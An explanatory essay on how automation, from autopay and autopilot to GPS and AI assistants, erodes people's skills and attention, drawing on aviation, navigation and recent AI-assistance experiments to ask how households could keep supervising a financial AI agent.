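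Another of Sexton's results supports his explanation. Low-income customers who had joined budget billing, which spreads the cost of the expensive seasons evenly over the year, used 7% more electricity. Budget billing doesn't require automatic payment, but it also weakens the connection between using electricity and feeling the cost, because a hot August no longer produces a large bill in September.

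Lost skill probably does not explain any of this. Reading an electricity bill takes little skill, and people who stop opening their bills can presumably still understand them. Sexton did not test that, but if he is right about the cause, the remedy is to get people to look at their bills again. In Duke Today, he argued that utilities could reduce demand cheaply by making prices more noticeable. One of his suggestions was to require customers, at least once a month, to open a message and click before a payment goes through. That would make automatic payment more like the French robo-adviser, with the same risk that people click without reading.

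An AI agent could also help Ana review her bills. Ordinary automatic payment pays a $150 bill just as it would a $100 one, but an agent could tell her that the household used 6% more electricity than last year and ask whether she knows why. She might then be better informed than when she paid the bills by hand, provided the agent's maker designed it to raise such things and she reads the message.

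### Automatic payments on a credit card

Credit cards illustrate both the value and the main danger of automatic payment. Suppose Ben owes $3,000 on a card that charges 1.5% interest a month. During an expensive winter, he sets up automatic payments of the minimum, which is the month's interest plus 1% of the balance. His first payment is $75, and the payments shrink as the debt does. If he buys nothing more with the card and never changes the setting, he will still owe about $1,640 after five years, compared with little more than $100 if he had kept paying $75 a month.

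Ben may understand all of this and simply have forgotten about the setting. The card company's records would look the same if he didn't understand it, but a researcher could find out by showing him the statement and asking what he would change. His problem is inattention if he immediately raises the payment, and lack of knowledge if he can't see why the debt is falling so slowly.

Automatic payment still protects Ben from forgetting to pay, as long as his account has enough money. Without it, two $35 late fees in a year would cost him about as much as the extra electricity in the earlier example, and missed payments could make it harder for him to borrow. Someone who often forgets bills may be better off with automatic payment even if they pay less attention to what they spend. If Ben can afford it, he can also avoid the interest by setting the card to pay the full balance automatically each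 month.

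## Airline pilots and the autopilot

Payment and login records can't show whether Ben has forgotten how to run the household's finances or just stopped looking at them. Aviation researchers can make this distinction in pilots by putting them in a simulator, switching off the automation and watching them fly. Many airline pilots have also spent most of their careers supervising automation, so its effects have had time to appear.

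On a large airliner, the autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight director calculates and displays the control movements the plane needs, so a pilot flying by hand can follow them. The crew enter the route into the flight management computer before departure, and the computer then calculates times, distances and fuel, tracks the plane's position and directs it from one point to the next. Another system monitors the plane for failures and suggests what to do about many of them.

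The crew still have to check this work and take over if something goes wrong. For example, the computer calculates the point where the plane should begin its descent, and the pilots are supposed to check the answer with a rough calculation of their own (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*). Ana and Ben are in a similar position with their agent, except that nobody has told them what to check.

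### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why this division of labour causes trouble. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mostly about industrial plants, with some examples from aviation.

She starts with the designers, who automate a job because they think people do it unreliably. They can only automate what they know how to specify, so the human operator is left with the rest, including abnormal situations, which are usually the hardest part of the job.

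Operators who only monitor a machine stop practising. A skilled operator can adjust a process smoothly with a few well-timed actions, but this skill fades without use, and after years of monitoring, operators may be beginners again. They then have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is harder than the work they used to do every day.

Knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge also thought that people learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, and that classroom teaching can't replace this experience. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who, like Ben, had learned the work by hand, and that later operators, like Clara, would lack their knowledge.

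The operator's remaining job is to monitor the machine, which people do badly. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

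Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators get the least practice with them. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them simulators to practise on.

Her paper is better as a source of predictions than as proof, because it relies on scattered studies and general reasoning. Some of it also doesn't fit household finance very well. Ana doesn't have to watch her bank balance for half an hour straight, and could catch many errors by reading one statement a month. But she would have the same difficulty judging a system that draws on more information than she has. If the agent has compared 200 savings accounts and she has looked at two, she can tell whether its choice is reasonable but not whether it is the best one.

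Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that prolonged use of agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them, and that people who use agents for unfamiliar tasks may never become expert enough to step in. Much of the evidence they cite about agents comes from software developers.

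### Flying without the computers

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, most of them in highly automated planes. Each spent about five hours in the experiment and flew into Memphis, an airport that was new to most of them. A second pilot carried out routine requests but did not point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

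The researchers first tested hand-flying. They switched off the autopilot and then the flight director, while the flight management computer continued to supply the route. In a separate navigation test, the pilots had to find their way without that computer, using charts and radio beacons. The table shows some of the errors pilots made with the relevant automation switched off.

| Skill | Error | Frequency |
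|---|---|---|
| Hand-flying during arrival | Off the assigned course | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Hand-flying during arrival | More than 300 feet from the assigned altitude | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Hand-flying during arrival | More than 10 knots from the assigned speed | 7 of 48 assignments |
| Navigation | Failed to set the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Navigation | Misjudged the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
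| Navigation | Descended below the permitted minimum | 3 of 16 pilots |
| Navigation | Flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 pilots |

The pilots had kept most of their hand-flying skills, although only two said they practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off. They had more trouble in the busy period after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speed targets while flying by hand with the flight director on.

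Navigation was much worse, and only one pilot made none of the errors that the researchers counted. The pilots still knew how to use the equipment, since all but one tuned the radio beacon correctly and all but one reached it. The serious errors came later, when they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. In an Inside Science article, Casner called keeping this mental picture of the flight up to date "flat-out intellectual work". Ben's equivalent would be remembering how to make a transfer but forgetting that the insurance payment leaves the account two days before his salary arrives.

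The pilots were also better at noticing that something was wrong than at working out what it was. The researchers switched off the automatic warnings and introduced three instrument faults, and the pilots remarked on a problem in 47 of 48 cases. But when one altimeter gave false readings, five of the 16 pilots did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five drifted off their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures. Likewise, a course on spotting well-known scams might not help Ana much when her agent makes an unfamiliar mistake.

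This withdrawal test had no earlier score for comparison, so it can't prove that the pilots had once navigated better. But all 16 said they had received considerable training in navigating by radio beacon, and none still practised it, so forgetting is the most likely explanation. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that supports this explanation. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported training pilots to proficiency and testing them again after four months without flying. The pilots still controlled the plane well, but their memory for procedures and ability to track the flight had deteriorated significantly.

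About every two minutes, the experimenters asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. During the navigation tests, pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, but lose them if they think about something else. Another possible explanation is that less able pilots find it harder to concentrate, and a correlation among 16 people can't rule that out. If Casner and colleagues are right, Ben could stay in practice without doing the work himself by predicting what the agent should do each month and comparing his prediction with what it did.

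### Recent practice

Short-haul pilots take off and land several times a week, while long-haul pilots may land only a few times a month. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) used this difference to study how practice affects hand-flying. A European airline randomly selected 126 of its pilots to fly a simulated approach to Munich without the autopilot or flight director. Random selection matters because pilots who volunteer for such tests may be unusually confident in their skills. The figures below are group averages from *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a later analysis of the same pilots.

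| Group | Age | Total flying hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 3,438 | 6 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 7,204 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 43 | 11,276 | 18 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 50 | 14,969 | 24 | 3.5 |

Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. The type of route a pilot flew predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. The short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers and had left flight school earlier, which helps rule out age as the explanation.

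The type of aircraft is harder to rule out as a cause. All the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and all the long-haul pilots flew the A340, which is more than four times as heavy. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but the difference in aircraft may still explain some of the gap. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) avoided this problem by testing only Boeing 737 pilots. He too found that recent hand-flying mattered more than long-term experience, particularly for keeping to the right speed.

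Another simulator study, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, gives a sense of how large the decline might be. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. Most pilots in both groups stayed within the limits for a pilot's licence test, but seven captains and two first officers did not. With such small numbers, that difference could be due to chance, but the captains' typical deviations were also more than twice as large as the first officers'.

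These results look less favourable to hand-flying than those of Casner and colleagues, partly because they counted large errors, such as being 300 feet off the assigned altitude, while the European researchers measured small deviations. A pilot can be noticeably less precise and still fly safely. Similarly, Ben could take 20 minutes over a transfer that used to take him two and still get it right.

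Pilots may not know how rusty they are. For *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an American airline pilot's licence. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, pilots in Gillen's research also overrated their own skills. Households that overrate their financial knowledge would likewise have trouble deciding when they need practice.

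### Missing what the automation missed

A pilot with excellent skills can still miss an error by not checking. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in two experiments with 40 people (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). In four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator, participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants had to catch themselves.

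For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the consistent routine were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed. The researchers called this the first experimental evidence that automation-induced complacency harms performance.

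When participants only had to monitor, they caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine was consistent. This suggests that complacency depends heavily on how people divide their attention. It also qualifies Bainbridge's pessimism about monitoring, at least for half-hour sessions with failures to find. Ana, however, will never have monitoring the agent as her only task, because she has a job and got the agent to save time.

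Some inattention is sensible. Suppose the agent makes 40 payments a month and gets one wrong every two years. Ana would have to check 960 payments to find the error. At ten seconds each, that would take two hours and 40 minutes, which is worth it for a $2,000 mistake but not for a $15 one, so she might do better to check only the large payments.

Making the agent less consistent would be a poor way to keep Ana alert. Bainbridge warned against deliberately raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. In their research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. If the same is true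 of financial decisions, having Ben also look at the agent's recommendation won't be enough to protect Ana, and a warning to "check carefully" will do little for either of them.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recognised the stall, and the plane hit the water less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

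The BEA's explanation included a lack of training in flying by hand and handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. The investigators also thought cues from the flight director might have led the crew to believe they were doing the right thing.

Later writers often treat the crash as an example of skills lost to automation. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar list it among accidents that suggest inadequate manual flying due to a lack of recent practice and training. That reading is plausible, but pilots who have never practised hand-flying at high altitude resemble Clara more than Ben. One accident also can't show how the same crew would have flown after careers with less automation.

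Casner and colleagues tested a similar failure by blocking the sensors so that every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false. All but one of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then correctly lowered the nose, and 15 eventually diagnosed the problem. But half of the pilots triggered the warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times. Even experienced pilots with time to recover found this kind of failure confusing, so lost skill may not fully explain the crash.

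### Keeping pilots in practice

Regulators have responded by encouraging pilots to fly by hand more often. Werfelman (2022), in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*, reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was drafting guidelines that suggested more opportunities for manual flying, because it was concerned about persistent weaknesses in how crews manage automation. The final version, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends practices to airlines and training centres for manual flying, managing automated systems, and monitoring the flight while another pilot or the autopilot is flying.

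The evidence that extra hand-flying would help is mostly indirect. Pilots with more recent practice fly more precisely, but this doesn't show that a few extra manual landings would bring a long-haul captain up to the standard of a short-haul one. A better test would randomly assign some pilots to extra manual flying and compare their skills with those of the other pilots a year later.

What pilots practise also matters. Casner and colleagues think that steering by hand while following the flight director probably isn't enough to keep a pilot's instrument-reading skills sharp, and the larger problems in their experiment were in navigation and diagnosis. They recommend more practice at those tasks and more active monitoring, but doubt whether people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails. For Ben, pressing the transfer button himself once a month would be like following the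 flight director. He would get more useful practice by choosing the account before he sees the agent's choice.

### What carries over to household finance

Pilots reach a tested standard before an airline puts them in charge of a plane. Casner and colleagues caution that their encouraging results for hand-flying depend on this early mastery. Ben's fifteen years of managing the accounts may have given him similar mastery, but Clara has nothing comparable, so from the start she would be less able to supervise an agent.

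Pilots are also retested throughout their careers, so the aviation studies may understate how much skill households could lose without such tests. The long-haul captains in the study by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had four simulator sessions a year, and a quarter of them still strayed outside the licensing limits. Ben has no regular test of running his finances without the agent. But an approach in gusty wind requires much finer skill than a bank transfer, so Ben could get much worse at managing his money before it mattered.

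The skill pilots retained best, controlling the plane by hand, has almost no counterpart in personal finance. Working out why an account balance is $400 lower than expected is more like navigation and fault-finding, which pilots had trouble with. People may keep the ability to judge a savings offer longer, because it depends partly on general ideas that they probably forget more slowly.

Households may also get less feedback than pilots. In the simulator, an alarm alerted pilots who strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. Ana may get no such signal when her savings earn too little, and without one she can't correct the error or learn from it. Pilots' own lives also depend on the flight, which gives them a stronger reason to pay attention than people have with most household bills.

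A household usually has more time than a pilot to deal with a fault. Bainbridge pointed out that an automated process can shut down after a fault if stopping is easy and cheap, whereas somebody has to keep an aircraft in the air. Ana can usually pause the agent, leave the savings where they are and spend the weekend working out what happened, or telephone the bank. Losing practical skill is therefore much less dangerous for her than for a pilot, as long as she notices that something is wrong.

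## Drivers and satellite navigation

Drivers who use satellite navigation have more in common with Ana and Ben than airline pilots do. They adopted the tool for convenience, nobody retests them, and some younger drivers, like Clara, have never managed without it. Most researchers call these systems GPS, after the American satellite network.

### Turns and maps

A driver who goes from home to the hospital can gain both route knowledge and map knowledge. Route knowledge is a sequence of turns tied to places, such as left at the petrol station and second right after the school. Map knowledge, which psychologists call survey knowledge, is a sense of where the petrol station, the school and the hospital lie in relation to each other. If roadworks close the street by the school, the driver needs map knowledge to work out a detour.

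Route and map knowledge have rough equivalents in household finance. Ben's route knowledge is knowing which screens to click through to move money into savings, and his map knowledge includes knowing when each bill payment leaves the account. When the bank redesigns its website, he has to learn the screens again, but what he knows about the household's finances is still correct.

Turn-by-turn guidance can keep drivers from gaining either kind of knowledge. A driver who hears "turn right in 200 metres" only has to match the instruction to the next junction. She doesn't have to remember the previous turn, notice the school or keep track of which way she is facing.

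In a 2008 experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues, people walked six routes with a GPS device, with a paper map, or from memory after an experimenter had led them along the route once. *GPS use and navigation ability*, a research review by Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), reports that the groups were equally good at reaching their destinations. But the GPS users walked further and stopped more often than the other two groups, and were worse than the people walking from memory at judging directions and drawing the route. That last comparison is a little unfair, because the people walking from memory had covered each route twice.

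The devices of 2008 may also have contributed to the problem. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that the researchers thought participants were unfamiliar with GPS and that the screen was often too small to show both their position and their destination. But newer devices have not removed the effect. Sugimoto, Kusumi and colleagues found in *Online mobile map effect* (2021) that people learned less about a route with a smartphone map than with a paper one. In *An exploratory real-world wayfinding experiment* (2021), people drove their own cars to an address in an unfamiliar neighbourhood, and those who followed Google Maps were much worse at recognising landmarks afterwards than those who had used a paper map.

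These experiments show that people learn less about a place when a device leads them through it, so Clara might know her own town poorly after years of driving with one. The experiments don't show that she would be worse than other people at learning a new town without one.

### Fifty drivers in Montreal

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, looked for this more general loss in 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use from detailed questions about their habits, then put the drivers in virtual mazes without a navigation aid.

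In one maze, 12 paths led from a central platform into a landscape with mountains, trees and pyramids. Participants saw the paths two at a time and had to learn which path in each pair hid an object. They could memorise a response, such as going left on seeing the pyramids, or learn where the right path lay in relation to the landscape. Then the researchers paired the paths differently without moving the objects, so someone who had memorised "go left" would often choose the wrong path. Participants had two attempts at this test, each with a maximum score of four. In a second maze, with eight paths, they also drew a map and described the landmarks they had used.

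The table shows how GPS use correlated with some of the scores, with 95% intervals in brackets. A negative number means heavier users did worse. The right-hand column covers a smaller group that Dahmani and Bohbot retested about three years later, and relates GPS use between the two tests to the change in each score.

| Measure | 50 drivers, lifetime GPS hours | 13 drivers, GPS hours since first test |
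|---|---|---|
| Re-paired paths, first attempt | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.05 (−0.60 to 0.60) |
| Re-paired paths, second attempt | −0.08 (−0.36 to 0.15) | −0.68 (−0.91 to −0.10) |
| Map drawing | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.52 (−0.79 to −0.21) |
| Landmarks used | −0.21 (−0.38 to −0.05) | −0.32 (−0.68 to −0.05) |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26 (−0.42 to −0.09) | −0.57 (−0.95 to 0.61) |

The correlations among the 50 drivers are weak. With a correlation of −0.22, GPS use accounts for about 5% of the differences between people's scores. Dahmani and Bohbot compared three measures of GPS habits with 11 scores, and nine of the 33 correlations were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce one or two, so the association is probably real, although several of the scores overlap.

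The follow-up is very weak evidence, despite its larger correlations. Dahmani and Bohbot had not planned to retest anyone, and many participants had moved away or could not be reached, so the follow-up included only 13 people. The interval for the largest correlation runs from −0.91 to −0.10, which means GPS use could account for anywhere from about 1% to more than 80% of the differences in how scores changed. Dahmani and Bohbot calculated significance by repeatedly resampling their data. A conventional two-sided test with 13 people and two control variables requires a correlation stronger than about 0.60, and three of the seven follow-up correlations they call significant are weaker than that.

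The results on the re-paired paths are also inconsistent. In the full group, heavy GPS users did worse on the first attempt but not clearly on the second, while in the follow-up it was the other way round. The maximum score is four, so a few lucky choices could produce that difference. Correlations like these also don't show whether people got worse or improved less when they retook the test.

### Do poor navigators just use GPS more?

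Heavy GPS use and poor spatial memory could also be linked because people who get lost easily rely on GPS. Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule this out by asking participants to rate their own sense of direction. People with low ratings felt more dependent on GPS but had not used it for more hours (correlation 0.07). Dahmani and Bohbot therefore think it more likely that GPS use weakened spatial memory than the reverse.

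This check is limited because the drivers' self-ratings were a poor guide to their ability. The ratings were not significantly related to any score in the eight-path maze, and people who rated themselves highly did slightly worse on the re-paired paths. Someone who navigates badly without realising it could still use GPS a lot, and their answers to the questionnaire would not show it. In the follow-up, the correlation between GPS use and changes in self-rated sense of direction had an interval from −0.92 to 0.98, which is nearly the full possible range. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against drawing strong conclusions from so few people.

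Miola and colleagues combined results from 18 studies and found that the association between GPS use and navigation ability depends on which ability is measured. GPS use correlated at −0.18 with knowledge of one's surroundings and at −0.25 with self-rated sense of direction. Its correlation with wayfinding (choosing and following a route to a destination) was 0.07, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.41. They judged 69% of the studies in their wider review to have a moderate or high risk of bias, and they think causation could run both ways.

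Most of the wayfinding experiments measured how well people found their way while using GPS, so the result doesn't show that they can manage without it. One exception followed people who wore navigation glasses for about three hours a week over three months. The glasses had no significant effect on their wayfinding or their sense of where things were. This is closer to the kind of experiment needed on household finances, but Miola and colleagues rated its risk of bias as high, and three months is a short time to lose a skill.

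A larger study than any in the review also found that people who relied more on GPS navigated no worse. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) tested 822 people in the United States with Sea Hero Quest, a mobile game in which performance predicts how well people find their way in the real world. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that GPS makes people learn less about particular places, but only weak evidence that it damages their general ability to navigate.

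Age may matter too. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found that healthy older people who used GPS more were less confident in their sense of direction but showed no objective impairment in navigation. One explanation the paper offers is that they learned to navigate before GPS became common. If so, they resemble Ben, and their results are little reassurance about Clara.

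### Navigation aids that help people learn

If people learn little from GPS because they don't have to pay attention to their surroundings, a different design might help. Brügger, Richter and Fabrikant (2019), in *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?*, tested this with 64 people in Zurich. Participants followed an 800-metre route through an unfamiliar neighbourhood with a map on a tablet. They then unexpectedly had to walk back the same way without the map.

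Half the participants chose three landmarks along the way and typed a short description of each. For the other half, the tablet vibrated and displayed a description of a landmark the researchers had chosen. Within each half, some people could always see their position on the map, while others had to press a button to see it for ten seconds.

| Landmarks | Own position on the map | People who took a wrong turn on the way back |
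|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the walker | Button | 3 of 16 |
| Chosen by the walker | Always visible | 3 of 16 |
| Chosen by the researchers | Button | 10 of 16 |
| Chosen by the researchers | Always visible | 6 of 16 |

Choosing landmarks did not make the outward walk significantly slower, even though people stopped to type. The button did not help people learn the route. Those who had the button but no landmarks to choose typically pressed it 14 times, compared with three times for those who also chose landmarks, and they made the most mistakes on the way back. An AI agent could likewise give Ana more buttons to press without teaching her anything about her savings. She would probably learn more if it asked her which feature of an account matters most to her.

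The benefit of choosing landmarks may be smaller than the difference in the table. No group used a plain map without landmarks, and the vibrating notices may have distracted people, so some of the difference could come from the notices making results worse.

People can also learn from landmarks they did not choose. Gramann, Hoepner and Karrer-Gauss (2017), in *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems*, had 46 people drive through a simulated city. One group heard ordinary instructions to turn at the next intersection. A second heard the name of a landmark and a fact about it, such as "Please turn right at the concert hall. Here you can attend concerts." A third heard landmark facts tailored to their own tastes, such as their favourite film. When they drove the same seven-turn route again without guidance, the first group averaged 4.9 errors, the second 2.3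 and the third 1.5, though the difference between the two landmark groups could be due to chance.

The landmark instructions didn't make driving feel more demanding. They may have worked better than the notices in Zurich because they tied each landmark to a decision. A financial agent could do the same by saying "I'm moving $5,000 to the new account because the old one's bonus rate ends on Friday" instead of giving a separate tip about bonus rates.

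Gramann and colleagues tested people within an hour and could not assess their map knowledge because their drawings were too poor. Later experiments with similar instructions found benefits after two or three weeks. Other research suggests that people learn mainly what a display emphasises. *Where are we going and where have we been?* found that maps highlighting local features improved people's route knowledge but not their map knowledge, while maps highlighting the overall structure of an area did the opposite. *Using virtual global landmark to improve incidental spatial learning* (Liu, Singh and Lin, 2022) found that people drew better maps of a virtual environment after exploring it with the outline of a distant landmark kept in view.

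An agent that explains each transfer might therefore teach Clara how transfers work but not how her pension, savings and debts fit together. She might need a regular overview for that. The navigation experiments mostly tested what people remembered about a place after one trip, so they don't show whether such explanations would preserve her competence over many years.

### Wrong turns and poor pensions

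A driver usually discovers a wrong turn within minutes, even if she has no mental map of the area, but a poor pension choice can stay hidden for decades. Suppose Clara starts work at 25, and her agent puts her pension in a fund that charges 1% a year when a nearly identical one charges 0.2%. She pays in $3,000 at the end of each year for 40 years, and the investments return 5% a year before charges. She will retire with about $285,000, instead of the $345,000 she would have had in the cheaper fund. In the second year, the higher charge costs her about $24, which is too little to notice among the ordinary movements of the market.

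Most drivers, however, lose very little by not knowing the route. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 249 people and found that they used GPS most for estimates of travel time and traffic. Even a driver who knows every street can't see a traffic jam five miles ahead, so GPS gives her information she couldn't get from practice. If her phone dies, she can follow road signs or ask for directions, and she may arrive half an hour late. Avoiding that delay isn't worth spending hours memorising streets.

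The same argument applies to many of Ana and Ben's practical skills. If the agent stops working, Ben can relearn the transfer screens in an evening, and if it misses a bill, the electricity company will send a reminder.

The argument works because failures in city driving are usually obvious and do little harm. Dahmani and Bohbot describe how failures can be fatal in northern Canada, where Inuit travellers traditionally find their way by wind, snowdrift patterns and the stars. The most direct route on a GPS device may cross dangerous ground, and a traveller who depends on the device could die if it breaks.

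A pension mistake is rarely that serious, but it is much harder to notice than a wrong turn. A driver whose GPS adds five minutes to her commute may never find out either, but she loses the same five minutes each day, while the loss from a high pension charge compounds. Clara could safely forget which screen shows her pension, as long as she knows that funds charge fees and remembers to ask what hers costs.

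## What people can do after an AI assistant is taken away

Nobody knows how well the Montreal drivers would have navigated if they had never used GPS. Researchers who study AI assistants can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the assistant, then taking it away and giving everyone the same test. Any difference in scores then probably comes from the assistant, not from differences between people who choose to use one and people who don't.

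Most of these experiments lasted about an hour or less, and none tested household finance. Participants solved fraction problems, wrote code or answered an email from an imaginary boss. The studies that cover months or years concern programmers, doctors and other professionals, and most of those studies did not assign access to AI at random.

A person who scores low without the assistant may have lost the skill or never learned it. They may also still be able to do the task but not try as hard, which a refresher course wouldn't fix.

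### Giving up on fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, the AI group had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5, which already had the solution to each problem, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. These participants knew they would have AI for only some of the problems, but it disappeared without warning before the last three. The control group worked alone throughout.

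Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying. Skipped problems also counted as unsolved. The table shows results for the final three problems in each experiment, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
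|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI. That rule and an attention check removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group. The remaining control participants were therefore probably better at fractions to begin with than the remaining AI participants.

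In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave everyone a three-question pretest before any help and excluded those who got every question wrong. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, about 12% and 13%. The gap in solved problems shrank from 16 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. Among people who had answered every pretest question correctly, the AI group still solved fewer of the final problems, 78% against 85%. The control group also had a panel of worked examples that disappeared before the final problems, so the change of screen is unlikely to explain the result.

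The reading experiment used practice questions for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Participants read two short texts that disagreed and chose how one author would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without AI, then three more without it. The gap between the groups was 13 points, which suggests the effect isn't limited to arithmetic.

Skill atrophy is an implausible explanation for these results, because adults don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes. Reduced effort explains some of the gap, but in the second experiment the AI group also did worse on the problems they attempted, solving about 79% of them compared with 83% for the control group. Practice may explain some of that difference, because the control group had just done 11 problems by hand, and one of the final three problems was identical to one of those 11.

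Liu and colleagues suggest that after a run of instant answers, working alone starts to feel unusually slow and hard. They also think people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't test either.

After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used it. The 61% who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. This doesn't show that asking for hints is safe, because the groups may have differed from the start. People who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, although they had worked without help, just like the control group. They were probably more able or more motivated in ways that three easy pretest questions didn't detect. The people who asked for answers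 may likewise have been less motivated to begin with.

Participants took the final test immediately, so the effect could have worn off by the next morning. They also had nothing to lose by skipping a fraction problem, whereas Ben would have $20,000 at stake.

### Learning a new tool with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people whose position was closer to Clara's because they had AI help from the first day. They asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None of the developers had used it before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All of them were told to work as fast as possible, had up to 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

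The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to the summary published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but the difference is large either way. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance. AI did help the slowest people, since everyone who had it completed the second task in time, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

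The developers who used AI trailed the control group most on questions about finding and explaining errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the control group ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. This is a concern for anyone who will have to supervise an AI agent. Since Trio was new to all the developers, those who used AI failed to form this skill rather than losing it.

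Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
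| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who asked for explanations did about as well as the developers without AI, and two of them did much better. But the groups were tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so someone curious enough to ask why the code works might have learned more anyway.

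Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in the company's fellowship programme. The main result is unfavourable to AI coding assistants. The more hopeful finding, that people can use AI and still learn, is more favourable to the company and rests on weaker evidence.

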